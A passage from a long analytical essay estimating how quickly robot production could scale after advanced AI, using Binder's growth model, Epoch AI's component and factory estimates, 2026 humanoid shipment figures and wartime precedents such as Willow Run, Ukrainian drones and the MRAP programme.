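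Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, even under pessimistic assumptions about cost. He thinks the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry ahead of demand. He also said he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries.

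Chips could limit production even if they account for a small share of spending. Suppose every machine in the invented economy also needed a part that cost almost nothing and was made by only one factory. The part would hardly register in the accounts, but the shops would stop without it. Input-output tables assume that an industry can expand as long as it receives more of its usual inputs. That assumption fits steel better than chips, which depend on a few specialised suppliers.

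Another reader suggested that the answer depends on the kind of chip. It would be hard to quickly build many more of the machines that print the smallest circuits, but chipmakers could expand output of older designs much sooner. A robot needs many ordinary chips for its motors and sensors, so only the chips that run its AI might be scarce.

How scarce AI chips would be depends on how much computing power each AI worker needs. If a robot needs one petaflop per second, an eight-chip server can run about 30 robots. The 20 million robots in the fourth year of Binder's model would then need about 670,000 servers, with 5.3 million AI chips and about 8 gigawatts of electricity. That would be a large but probably manageable order. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing power, they would need more than 500 million chips and 800 gigawatts, which is more than the average output of all American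 power stations. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### What the model leaves out

Binder models a planner who knows how long everything takes and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to guess at both, and they would compete for the same machinery. Binder expects them to bid up machine tool prices and construction wages, which would raise factory employment for a time. Some investors might also hold back, because each robot would earn less as the number of robots grew. A government that wanted robots for reasons other than profit could pay for them anyway.

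Binder also considers what would happen if AI could not do every job. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, since people who had lost other jobs could do the remaining tasks. But they would first have to learn those tasks. If the remaining work were repairing chip-making machines, an office worker would need years of training, so production might stop growing well before it had increased twentyfold.

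Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and some government would always allow it. He treats a few years of slow adoption as negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when estimating the date of an industrial explosion, but less so when estimating the buildout lag, which politics could stretch from four years to seven.

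Weapons such as robot soldiers count as consumption in the model because, unlike factory robots, they don't add to next year's output. If the invented economy gave a third of its spare machines to the army, its growth rate would fall from 0.57 to 0.38, and doubling would take 1.8 years instead of 1.2. Binder relies on the turnpike theorem, which implies that a planner with a distant goal should first build up industry as fast as possible and switch to the final product only near the end. A country that followed this advice would have few weapons for several years, so one that feared an attack would have to arm earlier and grow more slowly.

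The model also leaves out war. In a balanced economy that doubles every 1.2 years, losing half of all machines would set the buildout back by 1.2 years. An enemy could do more damage by attacking the industries that take longest to rebuild. Energy output takes the longest to double in Binder's model, so power stations and the grid would be the obvious targets.

Most importantly, the model starts with robots that can do any physical job at a known price. djbinder says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already complete. His August article does not estimate how long it would take after AGI to develop cheap, reliable robots, and any such delay would add to the four or five years.

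Economists broadly accept that full automation would greatly raise growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys theoretical models and finds that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did the research. Binder concludes that economists who predict only a few extra percentage points of growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology. Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

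## Counting factories and components

Binder's model starts with robots that already work, and lets the robot industry buy its inputs at known prices. In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière examine whether those inputs would be available. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, and that buyers have enough money to buy as many as factories can make. They estimate the buildings, workers and parts that manufacturers would need over the next three years. In this scenario, human engineers and managers run everything, and the estimates leave out robots building more robots.

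### Production in 2025 and 2026

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds in 2031, although factories made five times as many quadrupeds as humanoids in 2025. Denain and Rivière put little trust in the humanoid trend. The world makes only 16,000 humanoids a year, so one new plant can double output. Most humanoids also can't yet do much useful work, so people buy them for research and publicity. Those sales are a poor guide to demand for a robot that could replace a worker.

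They still give the trend some weight, because makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines. They project that the doubling time will lengthen to nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They consider quadrupeds a more reliable guide. Firms buy these for inspection, security and surveillance, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

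Humanoid robot shipments have kept rising quickly in 2026. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the year. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, expects about 60,000, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

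Compared with 16,000 in 2025, those totals imply a doubling time of six to seven months. The third quarter was only about 45% above the average quarter in the first half, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, but the longer doubling time fits the slowdown that Denain and Rivière assumed.

The counts depend on what qualifies as a humanoid. AgiBot, the largest maker, also sells robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. Its rival Unitree objects to counting these, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). For the same six months, Counterpoint counts 9,700 AgiBot robots and Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400.

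Their figures for what the robots do also differ, probably because they categorize uses differently. Smart Analytics Global attributes over 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint attributes 33.6% to entertainment, 27% to data collection and research, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Without data collection and research, Counterpoint's categories add up to 70.3%, so Smart Analytics Global's "commercial" category probably includes stage shows and trade fairs. Factories and warehouses took fewer than 4,000 of the 22,000 robots, and Counterpoint described those uses as still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

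According to a companion report from Epoch AI, robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people on typical tasks. A robot working 20 hours a day would therefore do between a quarter and four-fifths of the work that a person does in an eight-hour shift. The larger obstacle is getting a robot to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining. The surge in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine has not begun, and it depends on solving that problem.

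Nearly all current production is in China. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global, so all other companies together shipped fewer than 100 a month. The United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026). An American buildout would therefore start with far less experience and far fewer suppliers than the world totals suggest.

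### Factory space and workers

Denain and Rivière's figure of six to nine months for a new plant is the best case even in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of their reference points, went from breaking ground to trial production of cars in eight months. Refitting a car plant takes six to ten months, so it saves the most time in Western countries, where a new plant takes two years or more. Ford, for example, converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

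Tesla is now attempting such a refit for its humanoid, Optimus. At its factory in Fremont, California, workers removed the lines for two car models in 46 days, according to iXBT's *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Tesla announced its first production-standard robots in October, four to seven months after construction of the robot line began, if it began in the second quarter of 2026 as Tesla's update for that quarter suggests. This is in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate.

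Full production will take much longer. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants the line to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. He told investors in October that this would take at least a year, and iXBT reports that engineers still have to debug about 10,000 components and production details. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) describes the hand as the hardest part to get right and notes that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figure for robots made so far. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders in December that making Optimus at scale was substantially harder than building prototypes.

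Even on Musk's schedule, going from the first robot to full output takes longer than refitting the plant. In *AI 2027*, the two steps together take about half a year at converted plants.

To estimate how much floor space robots need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant that belongs to the American maker Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it will reach 60% of the target, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot. Then:

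10,000,000 robots a year ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the assumed rate is 12 to 40 times its current output. Car factories are better evidence for the assumed rate, since they make about 0.1 cars per square foot.

Denain and Rivière compare the total floor space with 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026) puts the Texas site at more than 10 million square feet, in which case about 11 would be enough. That is a large building programme, but the car industry needs about eight times as much space as 10 million humanoids would, roughly 900 million square feet to build the world's 90 million cars a year at 0.1 cars per square foot.

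Todd estimates by weight that the world's car plants could make about a billion robots a year. Estimating by floor space, at 0.09 robots per square foot, gives about 80 million for the same plants. The floor-space method assumes that a humanoid takes up as much room on the line as a car, which seems too much for a machine about a nineteenth of the weight.

Tesla is planning for much denser production. According to AutoSpies, it wants to add 5.2 million square feet in Texas and eventually make 10 million robots a year there. That would be about 1.9 robots per square foot a year, 21 times Denain and Rivière's figure, even though the new space also has to hold other projects. At their density, the space would produce fewer than 500,000 robots a year.

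A reader of Todd's post thought that comparing by weight made robots look too easy to build. Electric cars are simple and tolerate small errors, the reader argued, while a humanoid has many precise joints and needs individual calibration, so going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Part of this objection is out of date, since AgiBot had built 20,000 robots in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The point about calibration still applies to robots with skilful hands, which Tesla is finding difficult to make.

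The choice between the two methods matters less in the early years. Even 80 million robots a year is eight times the most that Denain and Rivière call plausible for the end of 2030, so the worldwide supply of buildings isn't the tightest limit, although fitting them out still takes time.

A shortage of workers is unlikely to be the limit either. Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. RoboFab plans for 500 staff, and the same ratio of staff to robots would require nearly 800,000 people at the 20 plants, but Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills.

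### Gears and other parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. It has to be precise, because play in the gears makes the limb shake or miss its target. A humanoid needs one at each major joint, typically 20 to 40 in all. Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

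| Reducer | Typical joints | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

At six per robot, 3 million planetary reducers are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. This ceiling assumes that nobody else buys the reducers. If other industries kept half of their usual supply, the ceiling would fall to 250,000.

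Better hands would further reduce the number of humanoids that could be built. Tesla's design has dozens of small motors in its hands, and Denain and Rivière estimate that if most makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If the total rose from 22 to 66 and all the additional reducers were strain wave gears, world output of these gears would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year, and the parts in short supply would be in the fingers instead of the legs. However, warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software has let robots with simple grippers do surprisingly precise work.

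Most other parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The next limits come at one to five million robots:

| Component | Humanoids a year from existing supply |
|---|---|
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
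| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Denain and Rivière think these estimates are probably too low, because public production figures are scarce. If they are about right, more reducers alone would raise output only to about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Reaching 10 million would also take eight times today's supply of torque sensors and encoders, so several suppliers would have to expand at once.

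Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production. Makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and need no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily near the robot makers that buy from them. Under current plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to reach at least twice its present level by 2028 and four times by 2030. They think a surge could plausibly raise it to 10 to 30 times the present level, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If output had already doubled when the surge began, it would have to grow by 70% to 150% a year for three years to reach that range.

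The machines used to make robot parts may also be in short supply. Goldman Sachs notes that makers of some parts depend on high-precision grinding machines, which are limited in number. To make 30 times as many reducers, suppliers might first need many more grinders, and the firms that make grinders would have to expand too.

Politics can also cause a shortage even when world capacity is ample. iXBT lists Chinese limits on rare-earth magnets among Optimus's unsolved problems. Musk told investors that the robot had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself, according to a call transcript from AllMind. He expected the early part of the increase in output to be "quite flat and long". If each robot uses six planetary reducers, Tesla's million robots a year would need twice the number the world made in 2025. Any other company expanding by as much at the same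 time would need the same amount of new capacity.

### What factories could be making by the end of 2030

After a surge at the end of 2027, makers would spend much of 2028 building plants, and shortages of parts would ease only after the first year or so. That leaves about two years of full-speed growth for humanoids and quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière arrive at the following annual rates for the end of 2030:

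| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, perhaps 20 million | No figure given |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The 8–15 million is their central estimate for quadrupeds, and they consider 20 million plausible but near the most that reducer supply could support. For humanoids, they say that making more than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Applying the speed-ups from past wars to their projection of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Counting factories and components therefore gives an estimate two to three times lower than extrapolating from past wars.

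The humanoid and quadruped ranges also depend on the same supply of gears. Denain and Rivière's ceiling for quadrupeds implies that each one uses four planetary reducers. Making 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds a year would take 62 million reducers, about 21 times the 2025 output. Making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would take 120 million, or 40 times the 2025 output. Denain and Rivière consider a 30-fold increase plausible, so factories probably couldn't make that many of both at once.

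Drone production can scale up sooner because most drones need neither precision reducers nor a specially built factory. Ukrainian makers assembled theirs in workshops at first, and larger plants came later. Propellers are the part most likely to run short, followed perhaps by chips, but propellers are much easier to make than gears. Drone makers also start with an output of 16 million a year, and the "clearly achievable" range is 6 to 12 times that. For humanoids, the range is about 90 to 190 times 2025 output. A government that wanted a large robot force within a year of the surge would have to rely mostly on drones.

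Market forecasts for 2030 are lower than any of these figures for humanoids. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million, and Bank of America 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). These forecasters are predicting sales, while Denain and Rivière ask how many humanoids factories could make if they could sell them all. Bank of America's starting point also looks too high. It expected 90,000 shipments in 2026, but Counterpoint counted about 38,000 in the first nine months.

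The date of the surge is at least as uncertain as its speed. Alongside the study, Epoch AI published a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus, which also has other questions on the subject. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected makers to sell about 3.5 million household humanoids before 2031. In Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 forecasters gave August 2030 as the likely date for a robot that could do this unaided. These groups are small, and assembling a computer is only one test of skill. But if useful robots arrived in August 2030 instead of at the end of 2027, the ranges in the table would apply to 2033.

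### Comparison with a million robots a month

The *AI 2027* figure of a million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, factories were making humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year, so they would have to multiply output by nearly 190 to match that figure. To do so by the end of 2028, they would have to double output at least every four months. If output kept doubling every six months, as it has in recent years, they would reach 12 million a year around the middle of 2030, though a trend with such a small base may not last that long.

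Part of the difference is that the scenario counts every new kind of robot. Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million humanoids and 8–15 million quadrupeds add up to at least 13 million, which is more than the scenario's 12 million, but two years later.

The rest depends on how much faster superintelligent managers would be than human ones. Cutting Denain and Rivière's three years to the scenario's 13 months would require a 2.8-fold speed-up, or about sixfold if the three years are compared with only the half-year or so of factory conversion. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, which covers both figures, but he offers no measurements to support this.

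Denain and Rivière expect the world's output of reducers (precision gears) to double by 2028 under current plans, which would be enough for about a million humanoids a year, or 83,000 a month. Building a million a month would take 24 times the 2025 output. Superintelligent managers would have to expand the supply that much in about a year, or superintelligent designers would have to find a robot that needs far fewer reducers.

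The task is much smaller if humanoids are a minority. If they made up one in ten of the million, and the rest were mostly vehicles and machine tools that need few of these gears, reducer output would have to rise only about 2.4 times, slightly more than suppliers already plan for 2028.

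## Wartime production as a yardstick

Nearly every forecast of a robot buildout cites wartime industry. Kokotajlo returns to the conversion of car plants in an interview summarised in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, and Denain and Rivière base their higher range for humanoids on past wars. Production records from the Second World War and Ukraine are good enough to check both comparisons.

### Growth before and after the shock

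Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. They estimated how much output multiplied each year before and after the shock. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

| Case | Before, per year | After, per year | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 8 months |
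| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 months |

The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. For the fighters, that is 8.3 ÷ 1.03, or about 8 months.

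Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, the range in the most comparable cases, which excludes rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then multiply the growth rate of each kind of robot by it. They expect humanoid output to be growing about 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2027, so a speed-up of 2.2 would make it 5.5-fold, faster than any case in the table. At growth rates that wartime factories reached, humanoid output of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 would rise in three years to 1.4 million at the Soviet tank rate, 4.4 million at the fighter rate and 18 million at the American tank rate. The fighter-rate figure is close to the 5–10 million that Denain and Rivière get by counting factories and parts.

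Even the fighter rate may be too high to hold for three years. The official counts in *Aircraft and Equipment* give the number of planes accepted from the factories each year:

| Year | Fighters | Growth on the year before | All military aircraft | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,689 | | 6,028 | |
| 1941 | 4,421 | 2.6x | 19,445 | 3.2x |
| 1942 | 10,780 | 2.4x | 47,675 | 2.5x |
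| 1943 | 24,005 | 2.2x | 85,433 | 1.8x |
| 1944 | 38,895 | 1.6x | 95,272 | 1.1x |

Fighter output did not grow 2.8-fold in any of these years, so Denain and Rivière may have started from an earlier year. Its growth slowed every year, and output multiplied by 14 between 1940 and 1943, whereas steady 2.8-fold annual growth would have multiplied it by 22. Growth in total aircraft output slowed even more, partly because after 1943 factories made fewer trainers and more large bombers, which take far more work to build.

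### Willow Run, from a pencil sketch to a bomber an hour

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* as a story, described to Patel the team's main precedent, the conversion of car plants to bomber production in the Second World War. He said it was the fastest conversion they could find, and that it took about three years from the decision until the factories made a bomber an hour. Alexander named no plant, but a bomber an hour was the target for Willow Run, which Ford built in Michigan to make the B-24 Liberator.

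Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, had the idea in January 1941, eleven months before the United States entered the war. In a memoir quoted in Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987), he recalled sketching a floor plan in pencil for a building a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. Another company had designed the bomber, so Ford's timetable leaves out the years spent developing it.

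The later dates come from *Chronology*, a list of events at the plant and in the housing around it. The Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent on 21 February 1941, and builders broke ground on 18 April. The plant finished its first B-24 almost 17 months later, on 10 September 1942. In March 1944, 38 months after the sketch, it was completing one every 63 minutes. A little over half of those 38 months had passed before the first aircraft was finished.

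Production at Willow Run stayed low after the first aircraft. The plant finished only 56 complete bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Critics called it "Will it Run". A Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated the plant, and in August 1943 the Army Air Forces confronted Ford for repeatedly missing schedules.

*Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, attributes much of the trouble to the government's constant changes to the bomber. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. Ford also had to learn which car-making methods worked on aircraft. In April 1943 it agreed to move some of the work to subcontractors.

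The plant also hired workers faster than housing became available. It had more than 22,000 employees in June 1942, and that August the state police evicted some who were camping nearby. The government had planned a permanent town of 6,000 homes, cut it to 2,500 and then switched to temporary housing. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments in August, by which time employment had already peaked at about 42,500. In *AI 2027*, many displaced workers move into special economic zones within a few months, and they would also need housing.

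Once the problems eased, monthly output rose from 37 aircraft in January 1943 to 453 in April 1944, by the museum's figures, doubling about every four months. (History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* instead puts the peak at 428, in August 1944.) Ford did this even though employment fell by a third between June 1943 and June 1944. At the San Diego plant of Consolidated, the bomber's designer, the labour needed per aircraft also fell, from 24,800 hours at the start of 1943 to 14,500 a year later.

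Ford planned to increase output from about 450 aircraft a month to 650, but in the autumn of 1944 the government cut its orders because it needed a newer bomber for the war against Japan. The plant had run at its target rate for about half a year. If a weapons factory takes three years to reach full speed, the military can easily need a different weapon by then.

Willow Run also contributed little to the early surge in bombers. American factories delivered 318 heavy bombers in 1941 and 2,615 in 1942, and complete aircraft from Willow Run made up only about 2% of the 1942 total. In 1943 its share was about 13%. Most of the rest came from firms that already knew how to build aircraft. If robot production followed the same pattern, existing robot makers, nearly all of them Chinese, would supply most of the growth in the first year or two, and converted car plants would matter later.

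Sorensen remembered all this more favorably, writing in his memoir that the plant took two years to build and "came through on schedule". Estimates of industrial speed based on the recollections of the people in charge will probably be too high.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine started with very little industry of this kind and expanded it while under attack. In 2022 its firms made about 3,000 to 5,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft steered through a headset showing live video. In 2025 they made about 3 million, according to Just Security. Output grew 600- to 1,000-fold in three years, doubling on average in a little under four months. That matched Willow Run's fastest growth and lasted more than twice as long.

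Small workshops assembled the early drones, and new companies kept entering the business. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, counted 41 new aircraft makers in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. It attributes the increase almost entirely to drones.

Figures for military drones of all kinds give a longer view of the slowdown. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* has the totals up to 2025 and the plan for this year:

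| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.8x |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 1.8x |
| 2026 (official plan) | 7 million | 1.8x |
| 2026 (independent estimates) | 5–6 million | 1.3–1.5x |

Kyiv Post reported the independent estimates, which include drone boats. Official claims are higher. TechRadar reports a figure of 10 million for 2026, and a deputy defence minister told a meeting of NATO legislators that Ukraine could make 20 million a year if allies paid for them. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the combined capacity of more than 160 companies at over 8 million FPV drones a year. That is well over twice what they made in 2025, so a lack of money and orders probably limited output more than a lack of workshops did.

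Denain and Rivière's figure for small attack drones, growth of 1.32-fold a year, looks far too slow beside these numbers. It is close to their estimate for all drones worldwide, which double about every 33 months, or grow 1.29-fold a year. This is probably because most of the world's drones are civilian, so even an enormous rise in Ukraine barely changes the world total.

Ukraine is the best precedent for a very short buildout. If humanoid output grew 600 to 1,000 times from its 2025 level in three years, factories would make 10 to 16 million in 2028, a range that includes the 12 million a year in *AI 2027*. But an FPV drone costs $300 to $400 and has no precision gears. The world also already had a large civilian drone industry making similar motors, cameras and circuit boards, so Ukrainian firms mostly had to assemble parts. The Council says that Ukraine now makes components at home, which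 implies that the early growth relied on imports. A humanoid maker growing that fast would also have to multiply the supply of precision gears, because no other industry buys enough of them.

Small workshops can also change designs more easily. A firm that assembles drones by hand can alter the next batch without rebuilding an assembly line, whereas Ford had to rebuild its line for each change to the B-24. By early 2026, three years after FPV drones first appeared at the front, Ukrainian firms were also making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day to shoot down Russian attack drones. A robot army facing an adaptive enemy would need redesigning too, and a plant laid out to make a million identical machines would be the hardest to convert.

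### How far the comparison carries

American military production began expanding before the United States entered the war. In 1939, Congress funded 3,251 military aircraft, which the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes as double the number on hand at the start of that year. President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 in May 1940. Aircraft output more than tripled in 1941, and almost all of that increase came before Pearl Harbor. American industry took a little over two years to reach its peak counting from December 1941, but about five counting from 1939. The starting date matters for tanks too, because their output was already growing 2.57-fold per year before the shock.

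If demand surges at the end of 2027, robot makers will have a head start too, because gear suppliers are already expanding. It will be smaller than the one rearmament provided in 1940, because the government had by then decided to buy, whereas today's suppliers are expanding for a market that may not appear.

The United States also had spare workers and machines in 1940, when it was still coming out of the Depression, with millions out of work and many plants running below capacity. Later it drew on people who had not worked in factories before, and about 35% of Willow Run's employees were women. Unemployment is much lower now, although an AI able to do most office work would change that quickly. Spare machinery is harder to find, and modern products depend on more specialised suppliers in more countries. An American plant in 1942 got most of its steel, aluminium and engines from other American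 firms, while an American robot maker would need gears and magnets that come mainly from Asia.

Governments also had wartime powers that companies don't have. In April 1942 the War Production Board banned all nonessential construction, which freed builders and materials for military work. The wartime growth rates depended on that kind of emergency power.

On the other hand, investment could be larger. The government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding the American aircraft industry, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Denain and Rivière point out that a robot able to replace a large share of manual labour would be worth far more than any product in their table, so investors might spend more and try harder to remove each bottleneck. But synthetic rubber suggests that there are limits to how much money can speed up production. That industry took four years to build from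 almost nothing, despite desperate need and heavy government spending.

Designers could also make the product easier to build. Ford replaced some riveted parts of the B-24 with single castings and swapped soft metal dies for hard steel ones, which lasted longer and were more precise. A superhuman designer could make many such changes before production began. How much this helps depends on the machine. Patel objected that a bomber was much less sophisticated than a humanoid robot, and Alexander replied that the bomber factories were less sophisticated too. Both points are right, and it is hard to say which matters more. A B-24 had more than 300,000 rivets. A humanoid is much smaller and has far fewer parts, but its joints need much finer tolerances.

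The strongest reason to expect faster growth now is that AI could improve management. The same official history reports that the United States had virtually finished providing factories by the end of 1942, within a year of entering the war. Fighter output then rose another 3.6-fold by 1944. Most of that growth came from learning to run existing plants, which meant training people, fixing tools, sorting out deliveries and settling the design. An AI that could advise every worker and follow up on every part would be most useful at this stage.

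### Testing the fivefold speed-up

The best-case speed-up Alexander gave Patel was lower than the fivefold one in *AI 2027*. He called the wartime effort "kind of a comedy of errors" and estimated that AI could go three times faster "if everything goes right", finishing in about a year.

Willow Run's dates show what each figure would require:

| Stage | Actual time | Three times as fast | Five times as fast |
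|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch to breaking ground | 3 months | 1 month | under 3 weeks |
| Breaking ground to first bomber | 17 months | 6 months | 3½ months |
| First bomber to one an hour | 18 months | 6 months | 3½ months |
| Total | 38 months | 13 months | 8 months |

Even at five times the speed, the whole process takes eight months. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows four or five months and the race ending about six. Judging by this precedent, the slowdown ending would need a speed-up of roughly eight times and the race ending roughly six.

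That is a little unfair to the scenario, because Alexander's example was not really a conversion. Ford put up a new building, while OpenBrain would buy existing car plants. A modern refit takes six to ten months, and Willow Run took 18 months to climb to full output, so the whole process would take 24 to 28 months at human speed. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to five or six months, which fits the race ending and nearly fits the slowdown ending. A threefold speed-up would cut it to eight or nine months, and production would reach a million robots a month in early 2029 in the race ending and around the end of 2028 in the slowdown ending.

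Human managers have already achieved part of the possible speedup in construction. Tesla got its Shanghai factory running in about half the time Ford took at Willow Run. To finish such a plant five times as fast as Ford did, AI managers would have to be more than twice as fast as Tesla, with less slack left to remove. The climb to full output has more room for improvement, because many of the delays there came from errors and confusion that a better manager might have avoided. Others came from the military customer's changes to the B-24, which a superintelligent factory manager would still have had to deal with.

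The difference between threefold and fivefold is therefore only a few months for the assembly plants, so the scenario's timetable is less implausible than it first appears. The parts are a bigger problem. Even if suppliers double their output of reducers by 2028 as planned, making a million humanoids a month would require a further twelvefold increase. At the rate of the synthetic rubber programme, the fastest growth in Denain and Rivière's table, that increase would take about 19 months. It fits the scenario's timetable only if superintelligent managers speed up the gear suppliers about as much as they speed up the car plants.

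## Urgent weapons programmes, from the MRAP to mass drones

The wartime records come from mobilised economies or, in Ukraine's case, a country under invasion. The United States built its Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, in the late 2000s without mobilising its economy. The Pentagon bought them urgently from private firms, under ordinary contracts and with plenty of money. The programme is a good benchmark for how quickly a modern bureaucracy can get a weapon to its troops when it badly wants to.

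### The ordinary pace

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In July, its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average time from the start of a major weapons programme to its first usable capability at just over 12 years. First usable capability usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had reached this stage took 11 years on average, and another 17 are expected to take more than 12. The 12-year average will probably rise because it leaves out six programmes that have no current date for reaching this stage, most of them because of long delays.

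GAO attributes the delays to immature technology, software faults and poor test results, among other causes. Officials also fix a weapon's requirements years in advance, so it can be obsolete by the time it arrives. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. The 12 years therefore include a lot of invention, whereas the MRAP needed almost none.

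### Twenty-one months without a decision

An MRAP is an armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a mine or buried bomb away from the crew. American troops in Iraq mostly drove Humvees, which are lighter and have flat bottoms. Roadside bombs caused about three-quarters of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The fullest account of the delay in replacing the Humvees is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). It found that a marine was four to five times less likely to die or be injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee.

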